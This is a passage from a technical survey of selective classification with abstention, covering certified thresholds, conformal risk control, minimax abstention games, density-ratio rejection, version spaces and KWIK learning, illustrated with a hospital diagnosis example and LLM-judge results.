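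Like marginal coverage, a certificate for the average error rate can hide a high error rate in region B. If the second score ranked region B's patients in random order below those in region A, the hospital could accept about a third of region B before the true selective risk reached 5%. Certifying each region separately would prevent this, except with probability δ, but would require at least 59 labelled patients from each region for a 5% target.

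*ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies thresholds for image classifiers, states that such guarantees limit an error rate in the population but don't cover individual images, a particular test sample or arbitrary changes in the data. The score and the list of thresholds must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) adds that a rule that always abstains satisfies the guarantee trivially.

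### Stability instead of multiple testing

Angelopoulos (2026) replaces the hypothesis tests with an argument about stability. Suppose the hospital picks the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target. If adding or removing one patient hardly changes this threshold, then a new patient is treated almost as if the hospital had already included that patient in the calibration data. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when the hospital removes one of n + 1 patients. The average loss ℓ can then exceed α by at most

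$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E[K]}{n+1}.$$

With α = 5%, 1,000 calibration patients and an average K of 10, β is 1.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues note that bounding the selective risk requires dividing β by the acceptance rate, a step missing from the corollary printed in Angelopoulos's paper. If the hospital accepts half of its patients, the bound is 5 + 3.8 = 8.8%.

K is small when the score ranks errors well, because the error rate then crosses the target once and moves away quickly. If the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, one patient can move the threshold a long way. The hospital doesn't know the average K, so it has to estimate it by resampling its data. Wang and colleagues point out that this estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

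Their own method avoids the estimate. It first certifies a conservative threshold, the "safe anchor", on separate data, then uses the calibration data to lower it by no more than a fixed number of places. They tested the method on question answering with a 20% error target. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger Qwen2.5 model answered 67% at the anchor and 78% after the extension, with an error rate of 7.8%. The method was very cautious here, since the model could answer practically every question with an error rate of 16%. On a set of trivia questions, the smaller Qwen2.5 model answered only 0.4%, whereas the earlier method, which lacks a valid guarantee, answered 35% with an error rate just below 20%.

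The older *Learn then Test* approach accepted more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee is also stronger in one respect, because it holds with high probability for the threshold the user gets, while the new method's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. The older method therefore still looks better for ordinary selective classification. Stability arguments may be more useful for problems with several parameters, where there is no natural order for testing the candidates. Angelopoulos's version also needs only exchangeable data.

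### Certifying more than the average error

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines abstention with prediction sets. The classifier accepts a chosen share of patients by confidence, then gives each accepted patient a set of possible labels. The certificate bounds how often these sets omit the true label among accepted patients.

Selection can destroy exchangeability. If the hospital sets the acceptance threshold using only the calibration patients, it treats them differently from the new patient. One version of the method therefore includes the new patient's score when setting the threshold, which gives an exact guarantee but requires repeating the calculation for every patient. A second version reuses one threshold and gives a high-probability guarantee. Both need a loss that never increases as the prediction sets grow. An accepted patient may therefore get a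 set of two labels rather than a single diagnosis, so the method doesn't replace a certificate for single labels.

A low error rate is also of little use if the classifier accepts only one patient in a hundred. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) simultaneously gives an upper bound on the selective risk and lower bounds on the acceptance rate and the average benefit. The benefit is the value of accepted predictions minus a fixed penalty for each abstention, like the one in Chow's rule. All three bounds remain valid after the user picks the best pair of thresholds from a grid.

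One risk bound uses the observed variance of the losses. Its margin grows more slowly, as the required minimum acceptance rate falls, than the margin of a standard bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. At a minimum of 4%, the corresponding factor in the margin is 5 instead of 25. On one image-segmentation task, this raised the highest certifiable acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. On another, with a loss of 0 or 1, a simpler Hoeffding method did better.

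Many errors are a matter of degree, such as the cost of pursuing a failed drug candidate. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, handle any loss L between 0 and 1. For each new case, they use the calibration data to construct an e-value, a non-negative number E for which the average of L × E is at most 1. The classifier accepts the case if E is at least 1/α. Since αE is then at least 1,

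$$\mathbb E\big[L\cdot\mathbf 1\{E\ge 1/\alpha\}\big]\le\alpha\,\mathbb E[L\,E]\le\alpha.$$

This limits the average loss over all cases, counting each abstention as zero loss. For a batch of new cases, Bai and Jin also control the average loss per accepted case by comparing the e-values within the batch. Both guarantees require only exchangeability and avoid bounds that must hold at every threshold simultaneously. However, they hold only on average over calibration sets and batches, and a batch with no accepted cases counts as zero loss.

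A pooled error rate can also hide a high error rate in a rare class. Suppose the hospital diagnoses 1,000 patients, and misdiagnoses 10 of the 950 who have bacterial infections and 25 of the 50 who have viral infections. The selective risk is 3.5%, but half of the patients with viral infections get the wrong diagnosis. Checking the "bacterial" diagnoses wouldn't reveal this, because only 25 of those 965 are wrong.

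Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit the error rate within each true class among the patients who receive a diagnosis. Their classifier assigns one label when a score is above an upper threshold, assigns the other when it is below a lower threshold, and abstains in between. For each class, they track the errors across every pair of thresholds with a single random process and calculate the exact probability that it crosses a critical level, so they don't need to correct for the number of pairs. Both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the score's quality.

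The method was tested on COMPAS, a data set about whether defendants reoffend, with a 25% limit on each of the two error rates. A standard method that had to classify everyone kept one error rate below 25%, but the other was far above it. With abstention, both were typically below the limit. However, the method needs enough labelled cases from each class, which can be difficult to get when one class is rare.

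### An application to language models

These methods need only a confidence score and a record of which answers were right, so they suit language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses an upper confidence bound to choose when a model should answer, and works with any uncertainty score.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge other models' answers. The judge sees two answers to the same request and predicts which one a person would prefer. An error is a disagreement with the human choice. If the judge's confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains. The three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old models now, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their quality.

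Jung and colleagues computed the confidence score by prompting each judge five times with different examples of human judgments and averaging the probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error from 22 to 10 percentage points. They then used 500 human judgments to set the thresholds, with δ = 10%.

The table shows results on Chat Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for a target of at least 85% agreement. Each row is an average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

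| Method | Acceptance rate | Abstention rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accept if its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 60.9% | 39.1% | 54.4% |
| Certified thresholds, three judges | 63.2% | 36.8% | 91.0% |

The certified system disagreed with people on 14.2% of the pairs it judged, and it met the target about 90% of the time, the minimum rate guaranteed at δ = 10%. The first row shows the result of treating an overconfident model's probabilities as accurate. In the second row, the threshold was fitted to the calibration data with no margin for sampling error, so it met the target only about half the time. The certified system also used more judges, so its higher acceptance rate isn't due to the bound itself.

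Chat Arena records only one person's preference for each pair, so the certificate covers agreement with individual, noisy judgments. Prompting each judge five times made the system almost three times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, the system still accepted 60.9% of pairs and met the target in 90.3% of splits, and it cost about two-thirds as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair.

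## Minimax abstention against worst-case labels

Certification methods take the confidence score as given, but Balsubramani's 2016 method produces the score and the guarantee together. It needs several classifiers, an upper bound on each one's error rate, and the unlabelled records of the patients it has to diagnose. It then finds the decisions that minimize the loss under the worst labels these bounds allow.

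### Two classifiers that sometimes disagree

Suppose two classifiers each assign one of two possible labels to the same 1,000 new patients. Each is wrong on at most 150 patients, and they disagree on 200. Exactly one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree, so the disagreements account for 200 of the at most 300 errors they make between them. That leaves at most 100 errors on the patients where they agree. Each shared mistake counts as two errors, so both classifiers can be wrong on at most 50 patients, or 5% of the total.

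With a rejection cost of c = 0.2, a hospital that diagnoses the 800 patients on whom the classifiers agree and refers the other 200 loses at most 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09 per patient. If it had to diagnose everyone, the lowest maximum loss it could guarantee would be 0.15 per patient, for instance by always following the first classifier.

No rule can guarantee an expected loss below 0.09. Suppose the true labels of the 200 disputed patients are fair coin tosses, and each agreed label is wrong with probability 1/16. Each classifier then makes an expected 150 errors, 100 on disputed patients and 50 on agreed ones, which the bounds allow. Diagnosing a patient has an expected loss of 1/2 if the patient is disputed and 1/16 if agreed, so a hospital that knew these probabilities would refer the disputed patients and diagnose the rest. Its expected loss would still be 0.09.

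### The game

Balsubramani describes the general problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. The label is +1 for a bacterial infection and −1 for a viral one, and hᵢ(xⱼ) is classifier i's label for patient j. The true label zⱼ can be any number from −1 to 1. Values in between represent random labels, so 0.5 means bacterial with probability 75%. A classifier's correlation with the true labels is the average of hᵢ(xⱼ)zⱼ over the n patients. An error rate of e gives a correlation of 1 − 2e, so an error rate of at most 15% means a correlation of at least 0.7.

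1. For each patient, the learner chooses a label gⱼ and a probability qⱼ of issuing it instead of abstaining.
2. The adversary sees these choices and picks any labels for which every classifier i has a correlation of at least bᵢ.
3. The learner incurs the average abstaining loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[q_j\,\frac{1-z_jg_j}{2}+(1-q_j)\,c\Big].$$

For fixed choices by the learner, the adversary has to solve a linear program. Lagrange duality replaces its constraints with one weight σᵢ ≥ 0 per classifier. Let the score of patient j be the weighted vote sⱼ = Σᵢσᵢhᵢ(xⱼ). Then

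$$\max_{z}\Big[-\frac1n\sum_j q_jg_jz_j\Big]=\min_{\sigma\ge 0}\Big[-\sum_i b_i\sigma_i+\frac1n\sum_j\big|s_j-q_jg_j\big|\Big].$$

Both sides of the problem are now minimisations, so the learner can fix the weights and pick the best qⱼ and gⱼ for each patient separately. Substituting these choices gives the value of the game:

$$V_c=\frac12\min_{\sigma\ge0}\Big[-\sum_i b_i\sigma_i+\frac1n\sum_j\Psi(s_j,c)\Big],\qquad \Psi(s,c)=\begin{cases}|s|+2c(1-|s|)&|s|\le1\\ |s|&|s|>1.\end{cases}$$

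Balsubramani calls Ψ the abstaining potential well. It is convex for c between 0 and 1/2, so finding the weights is about as easy as training a linear classifier. The optimal rule predicts the sign of the score with probability min(1, |sⱼ|) and otherwise abstains.

One can also work out what the adversary does at each score:

| Size of score | Learner | Chance that the label is wrong under the adversary's choice |
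|---|---|---|
| 0 | abstains | at least c, whichever label the learner considers |
| between 0 and 1 | predicts with probability equal to the size | exactly c |
| 1 | predicts | between 0 and c |
| above 1 | predicts | 0 |

The learner therefore follows Chow's rule for the adversary's labels and randomises only where predicting and abstaining are equally good. A score of 0.6 does not estimate the probability that the label is right. Balsubramani and Freund (2015) solved the game without abstention in *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, and likewise warned that its intermediate predictions are a defence against the adversary and not a form of calibration.

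For the two classifiers, b₁ = b₂ = 0.7. The problem treats them alike, so some optimal solution gives both the same weight w. Agreed patients then have a score of size 2w and disputed patients a score of 0. For w up to 1/2 and c = 0.2, the expression in brackets is

$$-1.4w+0.8\,\big[2w+0.4(1-2w)\big]+0.2\times0.4=0.4-0.44w.$$

Above w = 1/2 it is 0.08 + 0.2w. The minimum, at w = 1/2, is 0.18, and half of that is 0.09. Agreed patients have scores of ±1 and get a diagnosis, while disputed patients have a score of 0 and get a referral, as in the counting argument.

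The guarantee holds even if the weights are inaccurate, because half of the expression in brackets is an upper bound on the loss of the corresponding rule for any non-negative weights. For example, if the optimiser stopped early at w = 0.4, the hospital's loss would still be guaranteed to be at most 0.112.

### Why the game needs no prior or noise model

If the error bounds are correct, the true labels are among the labellings the adversary could have picked, so the guarantee applies to them no matter how probable they were. The noise can vary from patient to patient in any way, and the classifiers can make the same mistakes or different ones. The one-coin model started from an average error rate too, but it also assumed that every patient had the same chance of an error.

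An example that Balsubramani and Freund give shows how much an assumption about errors can matter. Six classifiers label six patients. Each classifier in group A is wrong on at most two patients, and each in group B on at most one. The votes are as follows:

| Patients | Group A (three classifiers) | Group B (three classifiers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | two bacterial, one viral | all bacterial |
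| 6 | two bacterial, one viral | all viral |

The classifiers in group A make at most six errors in total, and they are never unanimous, so at least one of them is wrong on each of the six patients. Exactly one is therefore wrong on each patient, which means the group's majority is always right and patient 6 has a bacterial infection. The minimax solution gives each classifier in group A a weight of 1 and each classifier in group B a weight of 0, although group B's classifiers are individually more accurate. It diagnoses all six patients with a guaranteed loss of zero.

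A common probabilistic alternative, the Dawid-Skene model, assumes that classifiers err independently given the true label. Suppose we give it equal prior odds and the correct error rates, 1/3 for group A and 1/6 for group B. For patient 6, group A's votes favour "bacterial" by 2 to 1, and group B's favour "viral" by 5³ = 125 to 1. The model assigns a 98% probability to "viral", so at c = 0.2 it issues the wrong diagnosis. Group B's three classifiers always vote together, but the model counts their votes as three independent pieces of evidence.

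### The trade-off between abstention and worst-case error

A second version of the game drops the penalty for abstaining and instead lets the learner abstain on at most a share α of patients. The adversary maximises the number of errors divided by the total number of patients. The smallest error rate the learner can guarantee, V(α), is convex and decreasing in α, and reaches zero at α = 1, where the learner abstains on every patient.

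For the two classifiers, the curve consists of two straight lines:

| Abstention limit | Decision | Worst-case errors, share of all patients | Worst-case errors, share of accepted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | diagnose everyone | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | refer half of the disputed patients | 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | refer all disputed patients | 5% | 6.25% |
| 60% | also refer half of the agreed patients | 2.5% | 6.25% |
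| 100% | refer everyone | 0% | none accepted |

In the second row, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives disputed patients a score of size 0.5. The hospital therefore diagnoses a random half of them, using the first classifier's label.

In the worst case, each extra referral prevents half an error up to the 20% limit and 1/16 of an error after that. A hospital with a rejection cost c should keep referring as long as each referral prevents more than c errors, so it should stop at the 20% limit if c is between 1/16 and 1/2, and refer everyone if c is below 1/16. In general, the slope of the curve at a given limit is −c, where c is the matching cost, so cost and limit are dual. The fixed-cost and fixed-limit problems have the same family of solutions, as Franc and colleagues found for a known distribution. To meet a limit, the hospital can solve the fixed-cost problem for several values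 of c and choose the one that gives the right abstention rate.

Because the curve is convex and ends at zero, the guaranteed error rate among accepted patients never rises as the hospital abstains more, whereas the observed selective risk of an ordinary confidence score can rise with more abstention.

The curve can also reach zero before the hospital has referred everyone. If the two classifiers disagreed on 30% of patients instead of 20%, the disagreements would account for all the permitted errors, and every label they agreed on would have to be right. A disagreement rate above 30% would prove that at least one of the error bounds was false.

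### Experiments on three data sets

Balsubramani tested the fixed-cost method on adult (predicting income from census records), secstr (protein structure) and mushroom (edible or poisonous). Each yes-or-no feature was one member of the ensemble. In a second version, each feature was a "specialist" that voted only when its value wasn't zero. The baselines were a support vector machine with a tuned margin threshold and a classifier trained with the double hinge loss. Every method had 1,000 labelled examples for mushroom and 10,000 for each of the other two datasets. The table gives the average abstaining loss.

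| Method | adult, c = 0.2 | adult, c = 0.4 | secstr, c = 0.2 | secstr, c = 0.4 | mushroom, c = 0.2 | mushroom, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Double hinge | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Minimax, basic | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Minimax, specialists | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

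At c = 0.2, both minimax versions did worse than the support vector machine on adult and secstr. The basic version had a loss of 0.20 on secstr, no better than it would have had by abstaining on every input. At c = 0.4, the specialist version was clearly the best on both data sets. On mushroom, every method was almost perfect.

Balsubramani calls the method "broadly competitive", which seems fair. Its performance is perhaps surprising, since a support vector machine favours large margins and the potential well favours small ones.

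However, the experiments don't test the guarantee. Balsubramani estimated each feature's correlation from labelled data, assumed the true value was within ε of the estimate, and chose ε by cross-validation. Allowing for this error adds a penalty of ε times the total size of the weights, which is a standard way to prevent overfitting. But an ε chosen for good performance may be too small for the bounds to hold.

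### Getting error bounds that hold

The guarantee requires the bounds to hold for the patients in the test set. Balsubramani and Freund obtain them from labelled patients drawn from the same distribution. They add one margin to each classifier's observed error rate for sampling error in the labelled set and another for sampling error in the test set. For p classifiers and m labelled patients, the first margin is √(ln(2p/δ)/2m), and the second has the test set's size in place of m. (The paper applies these margins to correlations, which vary over twice the range and need margins twice as wide.)

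Suppose both classifiers were wrong on 15% of 1,000 labelled patients, and the hospital has 10,000 new ones. At δ = 5%, the margins are 4.7 percentage points for the labelled patients and 1.5 for the new ones, so the bound on each error rate is 21.2%. If the classifiers disagree on 20% of the new patients, both can be wrong on up to 11.2%. The guaranteed loss at c = 0.2 is then 0.15, compared with 0.09 without the margins. With fewer than about 240 labelled patients, the margins would be so wide that the optimal rule would refer everyone.

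The hospital could avoid some of this loss by testing the final rule directly, if it has labelled patients on whom it can run both classifiers. Suppose the classifiers agreed on 800 of the 1,000 labelled patients and were both wrong on 50. An exact binomial bound on the share of patients both classifiers get wrong is about 6.3%, which gives a loss of about 0.10 if the hospital refers 20% of patients. Exact bounds on the two separate error rates give a slightly higher loss of about 0.11. Yu and Liu's 2026 certificate also starts from the losses of the rule itself.

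The game has an advantage when the error rates come from separate studies, so that there are no labelled patients with outputs from both classifiers. It also lets the hospital search over every possible rule without correcting for multiple tests, because the guarantee relies only on the p error bounds.

If the bounds are false, the guarantee no longer holds. At a clinic where each classifier was wrong on 25% of patients and the two still disagreed on 20%, both would be wrong on 15%. The hospital would lose 0.19 per patient, about twice the guaranteed maximum, and could not detect the problem from the disagreement rate.

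### Ensembles that add little

Accurate bounds don't help much if the classifiers all make similar predictions. Balsubramani and Freund compare two sets of three classifiers, each wrong on at most one of three patients. In the first set, a different classifier disagrees with the other two on each patient, so by the same counting as before, the majority is always right. In the second set, the three classifiers always agree, so combining them doesn't help. At c = 0.2, the optimal rule would diagnose everyone with no loss using the first set and refer everyone using the second.

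The hospital with regions A and B has only one classifier, which is wrong on 10% of patients. The minimax rule doesn't make the one-coin model's false assumption of equal error rates, but at c = 0.15 it also accepts every label, because its bound doesn't indicate where the errors are.

Balsubramani's method allows specialists, which are ensemble members that vote only on some patients and have error bounds that apply only to those patients. The hospital can enter its classifier twice, once for region A with a bound of 2% and once for region B with a bound of 42%. Each region then becomes a separate problem. The optimal rule accepts the classifier's predictions in region A, refers patients in region B, and loses at most 0.046 per patient. As with conformal prediction, someone has to choose the right groups.

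### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Planning for the worst labels can mean ignoring information about which labels are likely. Suppose c = 0.4, and the first of the two classifiers is wrong on 5% of patients, although the hospital can guarantee only that it is wrong on at most 15%. The minimax rule refers the disputed 20% and loses 0.08, while trusting the first classifier for everyone would lose 0.05. But the hospital couldn't know this from its bounds, and with less favourable labels, trusting the first classifier could lose 0.15, compared with at most 0.13 for the minimax rule.

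*Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (An and Dasgupta, 2024) compared the two approaches on ten real data sets. The task was to label examples by combining rules of thumb, such as "a document that mentions a goalie is about sports". The minimax method used 100 labelled examples to bound each rule's accuracy and the frequency of each label. It minimised worst-case log loss and had no reject option. One competitor was the one-coin Dawid-Skene model, which gives each rule a single error rate. The table shows four of the data sets. Giving both labels a probability of 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

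| Data set | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid-Skene | Error, minimax | Log loss, Dawid-Skene | Log loss, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Cardio | 35.0% | 39.8% | 3.1% | 13.74 | 0.20 |
| SMS | 31.9% | 9.7% | 13.5% | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Youtube | 18.8% | 52.4% | 24.3% | 17.63 | 0.50 |

The minimax method had the lowest log loss, or tied for it, on eight of the ten data sets. Its error rate was lower than the Dawid-Skene model's on six, equal on one and higher on three. A simple majority vote also made fewer errors than the minimax method on three data sets, so the method's caution sometimes increased its error rate.

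For abstention, the log losses are more informative than the error rates. A log loss of 13 or 17 means the Dawid-Skene model often gave the true label a probability close to zero. Chow's rule would have accepted many of those mistakes. The comparison is uneven, though, because the Dawid-Skene model estimated the rules' accuracies without labels.

An and Dasgupta also prove that, as the accuracy estimates improve, the minimax predictions converge to the distribution within a certain family that is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Dawid-Skene predictions generally belong to the same family, but the usual fitting algorithm can fail to find its best member. This minimax method therefore also converges to a pseudo-true model, and its probabilities can be wrong for particular groups. On a cancer data set with three rules, even the best member of the family had an error rate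 of 36% and a log loss of 0.65, only slightly better than a coin toss.

### Constraining the distribution instead

In Balsubramani's method, the adversary chooses the labels for a fixed set of test patients, whereas in other minimax methods it chooses a distribution, subject to constraints estimated from training data.

In *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018) keep the training inputs fixed and let the adversary choose any label probabilities that reproduce certain averages in the training data. One such average might be the mean marker level of patients with bacterial infections, weighted by how common those infections are. Their method allows abstention with any number of labels. It computes a score for each label and predicts the top one if its score exceeds the second highest by at least 1. Otherwise it predicts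 the top label with probability equal to the gap between the two scores, and abstains the rest of the time.

This has the same form as Balsubramani's rule, with the gap in place of the size of the weighted vote. Fathony and colleagues also suggest a deterministic version that predicts when the gap is at least 1/2. Doctors would probably prefer this version because it treats identical patients identically. However, the game's worst-case value applies only to the randomised rule, and only for distributions that match the training averages. The true distribution's averages will usually differ slightly from those.

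Minimax risk classifiers address that problem by allowing for sampling error. *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) minimises the worst-case error rate over all distributions that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Training also produces upper and lower bounds on the error rate. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) uses sets of distributions that contain the true one with a confidence level the user chooses, and proves that with suitable features the classifier converges to the best possible one. These guarantees cover future patients as well as a given test set. But both papers minimise the ordinary error rate, which has no term for abstaining, so a hospital would need to add a rejection cost to the objective.

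### Density ratios

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, start with a trained model and look for an "idealised" distribution of inputs on which the model would have a low loss, with a penalty for moving too far from the real distribution. The classifier rejects an input if the idealised distribution gives it too little weight compared with the real one. Distributionally robust optimisation usually does the opposite and looks for the worst distribution within some distance of the data.

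If L(x) is the expected loss at x and the penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{e^{-L(x)/\lambda}}{\mathbb E\big[e^{-L(X)/\lambda}\big]},$$

and the classifier abstains if ρ(x) is at most a threshold τ. Take the four equally large groups of patients from the first section, with λ = 0.2. The last column shows the effect of changing the sign back, which gives the distribution that a robust method would guard against.

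| Risk of a wrong diagnosis | Real share | Idealised share | Density ratio ρ | Worst-case share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 47% | 1.89 | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 32% | 1.27 | 11% |
| 24% | 25% | 16% | 0.63 | 21% |
| 45% | 25% | 5% | 0.22 | 61% |

At τ = 1 the hospital accepts the first two groups, and at τ = 0.5 the first three. The ratio falls steadily as the risk rises, so it ranks patients exactly as Chow's rule does. Soen and colleagues prove that their method recovers Chow's rule when the model is optimal. Without abstention, the worst-case mix would raise the error rate from 20% to 34%, and the density-ratio method does not protect against it.

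Computing the ratio requires the expected loss at each input. Soen and colleagues estimate this loss from the model's own probabilities after temperature scaling, and they list this as a limitation. The one-coin model would therefore give every patient a ratio of 1.

In experiments on gas-sensor readings, human activity and handwritten digits, the method matched or beat four alternatives when the model was well calibrated. Its lead shrank when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. On the noisy digits, some methods that trained the classifier and the reject option together could do better.

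*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a different ratio, the density of inputs the model classifies correctly divided by the density of those it gets wrong. With exact densities, this ratio would also rank inputs by their probability of error. The two densities can describe any kind of change in the data, so the method doesn't need to separate new kinds of input from familiar inputs that have become more common. But the densities have to be estimated, and a high ratio doesn't bound the error rate.

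## Abstaining where plausible models disagree

The minimax rule refers patients on whom accurate classifiers disagree, but it needs an upper bound on each classifier's error rate. Several other methods also abstain on disagreement but don't need such bounds. They start with a whole class of classifiers, drop or discount those that fit the training data badly, and predict only where the rest agree. Every label on which the rest all agree is correct if one of them is a perfect classifier, but otherwise they may all agree on a wrong label.

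### Version spaces

Suppose an infection is bacterial exactly when a blood marker reaches a threshold the doctor doesn't know. Marker levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the true threshold is 50. The doctor has seen eight patients, with viral infections at levels 12, 25, 38 and 44 and bacterial ones at 53, 61, 77 and 90. Any threshold above 44 and up to 53 fits all eight. These thresholds form the version space, the set of classifiers in the class that label every training example correctly. They disagree only about patients between 44 and 53, so the doctor refers these 9% and diagnoses everyone else without error.

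El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that this rule never makes an error if the problem is realisable, and that no other rule with the same guarantee can accept more patients. If a rule accepted a patient on whom two surviving classifiers disagreed, its label would contradict one of them, which could be the true classifier. The rule needs no prior, because it refers a patient whenever any surviving classifier disagrees with the others, however improbable that classifier seems.

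For a finite class F and m training patients drawn from the same distribution as the new ones, the rule has an acceptance rate of at least

$$1-\frac1m\Big(|F|\ln2+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, take any group of classifiers that agree on less than a share 1 − ε of patients. This group can be the version space only if all m training patients fall where its members agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2 to the power |F| such groups, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 2 to the power |F| times (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

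With 100 classifiers, 1,000 patients and δ = 5%, the rule accepts at least 92.8% of patients. A doctor who picked any classifier that fits the data and diagnosed everyone would have an error rate of at most 0.8%, because the standard error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Eliminating those errors can therefore mean referring about 7% of patients. With a million classifiers, the acceptance bound doesn't guarantee that the rule accepts any patients until the doctor has seen about 693,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some classes no acceptance bound could be much better.

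Other classes are much easier. The marker has infinitely many possible thresholds, but after 1,000 patients the gap around the true threshold would contain only about 0.2% of patients on average.

The rule can do much worse when the doctor measures two markers and the class contains every straight boundary between bacterial and viral. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's worst case, the two kinds of patient lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. A new patient on either arc sticks out beyond the straight segment between the nearest earlier patients, so some line that fits all the earlier patients puts the new one on the wrong side. The doctor then refers everyone, however much data there is. But if the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions, the acceptance rate approaches 100% as the data grow. The rule is easy to apply to lines. The doctor adds the new patient to the data once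 as bacterial and once as viral, and refers the patient if a line can separate the two classes in both versions.

### One mislabelled patient

The guarantee assumes that every training label is right. The table shows what a single wrong entry does to the example with eight patients.

| Training records | Thresholds that fit | Patients referred | Errors among accepted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 44 to 53 | 9% | 0% |
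| Patient at 44 recorded as bacterial | 38 to 44 | 6% | 6.4% |
| Patient at 25 recorded as bacterial | none | rule undefined | rule undefined |

The error at level 25 is detectable, because no threshold can make a patient at 25 bacterial and one at 38 viral. The error at 44 removes the true threshold from the version space but leaves other thresholds in it. The doctor then wrongly diagnoses every patient between 44 and 50 as bacterial. The referral rate falls, so the rule looks better than before.

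Omitting the true boundary from the class has the same effect. Suppose infections are also bacterial below level 10. None of the eight patients is in that range, so all the surviving thresholds wrongly agree that a patient at level 5 has a viral infection. Adding one patient with a bacterial infection below level 10 to the training data would empty the version space and expose the problem.

### Knowing what it knows

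The acceptance-rate bound requires training and new patients to come from the same distribution. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, drop this requirement. In their KWIK framework, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner either predicts or answers "I don't know", and it sees the true label only when it abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must never make an inaccurate prediction. It must also abstain no more than a fixed number of times.

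For a finite class F without noise, the learner can keep the version space, which is the set of classifiers consistent with the labels seen so far, and abstain whenever its members disagree. The label revealed after each abstention eliminates at least one classifier, so the learner abstains at most |F| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain instigator is present without a certain peacemaker. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner abstains on at most 89 evenings and predicts all the others correctly. Memorising the outcome for each group of guests could take 1,024 abstentions.

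A learner that is not allowed to guess may have to abstain many times. Suppose a label is positive exactly when certain features, out of a list of 40, are all present. A learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner must abstain whenever it is unsure, and the number of times it does so can grow as 2 to the power n/2 for n features, which is roughly a million here.

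The framework also allows noisy labels if the learner predicts probabilities. To learn a single error rate to within 10 percentage points at δ = 5%, a hospital must refer 185 patients and check their labels. If it uses the one-coin model and the first 185 patients all come from region A, it learns a rate near 2% and applies it to region B, where the true rate is 42%. Learning a separate rate for each region restores the guarantee but takes about 220 referrals per region.

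An empty version space shows that the class is wrong, but a KWIK learner's version space may never become empty, because the learner stops receiving labels wherever the surviving hypotheses agree. After the wrong entry at level 44, the doctor refers only patients between 38 and 44. These all turn out to have viral infections, which fits the surviving thresholds. The doctor never receives a label for a patient between 44 and 50, so the mistake is never corrected. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if the truth is outside the class, but they leave accurate prediction in that case as an open problem.

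### Agreeing with the best classifier in the class

If labels are noisy or the class is wrong, the class may contain no classifier that fits the data perfectly, so a rule can't be expected to make no errors on the patients it accepts. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) sets the weaker goal of making no more errors on those patients than f\*, the classifier in the class with the lowest true error rate. Its rule keeps every classifier whose training error is close to the lowest and predicts only where they all agree.

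The proof is short. Let f̂ be the classifier with the lowest training error, and write R for true error rates and R̂ for training error rates. Suppose that, with high probability, the two differ by at most s for every classifier in the class. Then

$$\hat R(f^*)\le R(f^*)+s\le R(\hat f)+s\le\hat R(\hat f)+2s.$$

So if the rule keeps every classifier whose training error is within 2s of the lowest, it keeps f\*. Wherever all the kept classifiers agree, f̂ and f\* make the same predictions and therefore the same errors.

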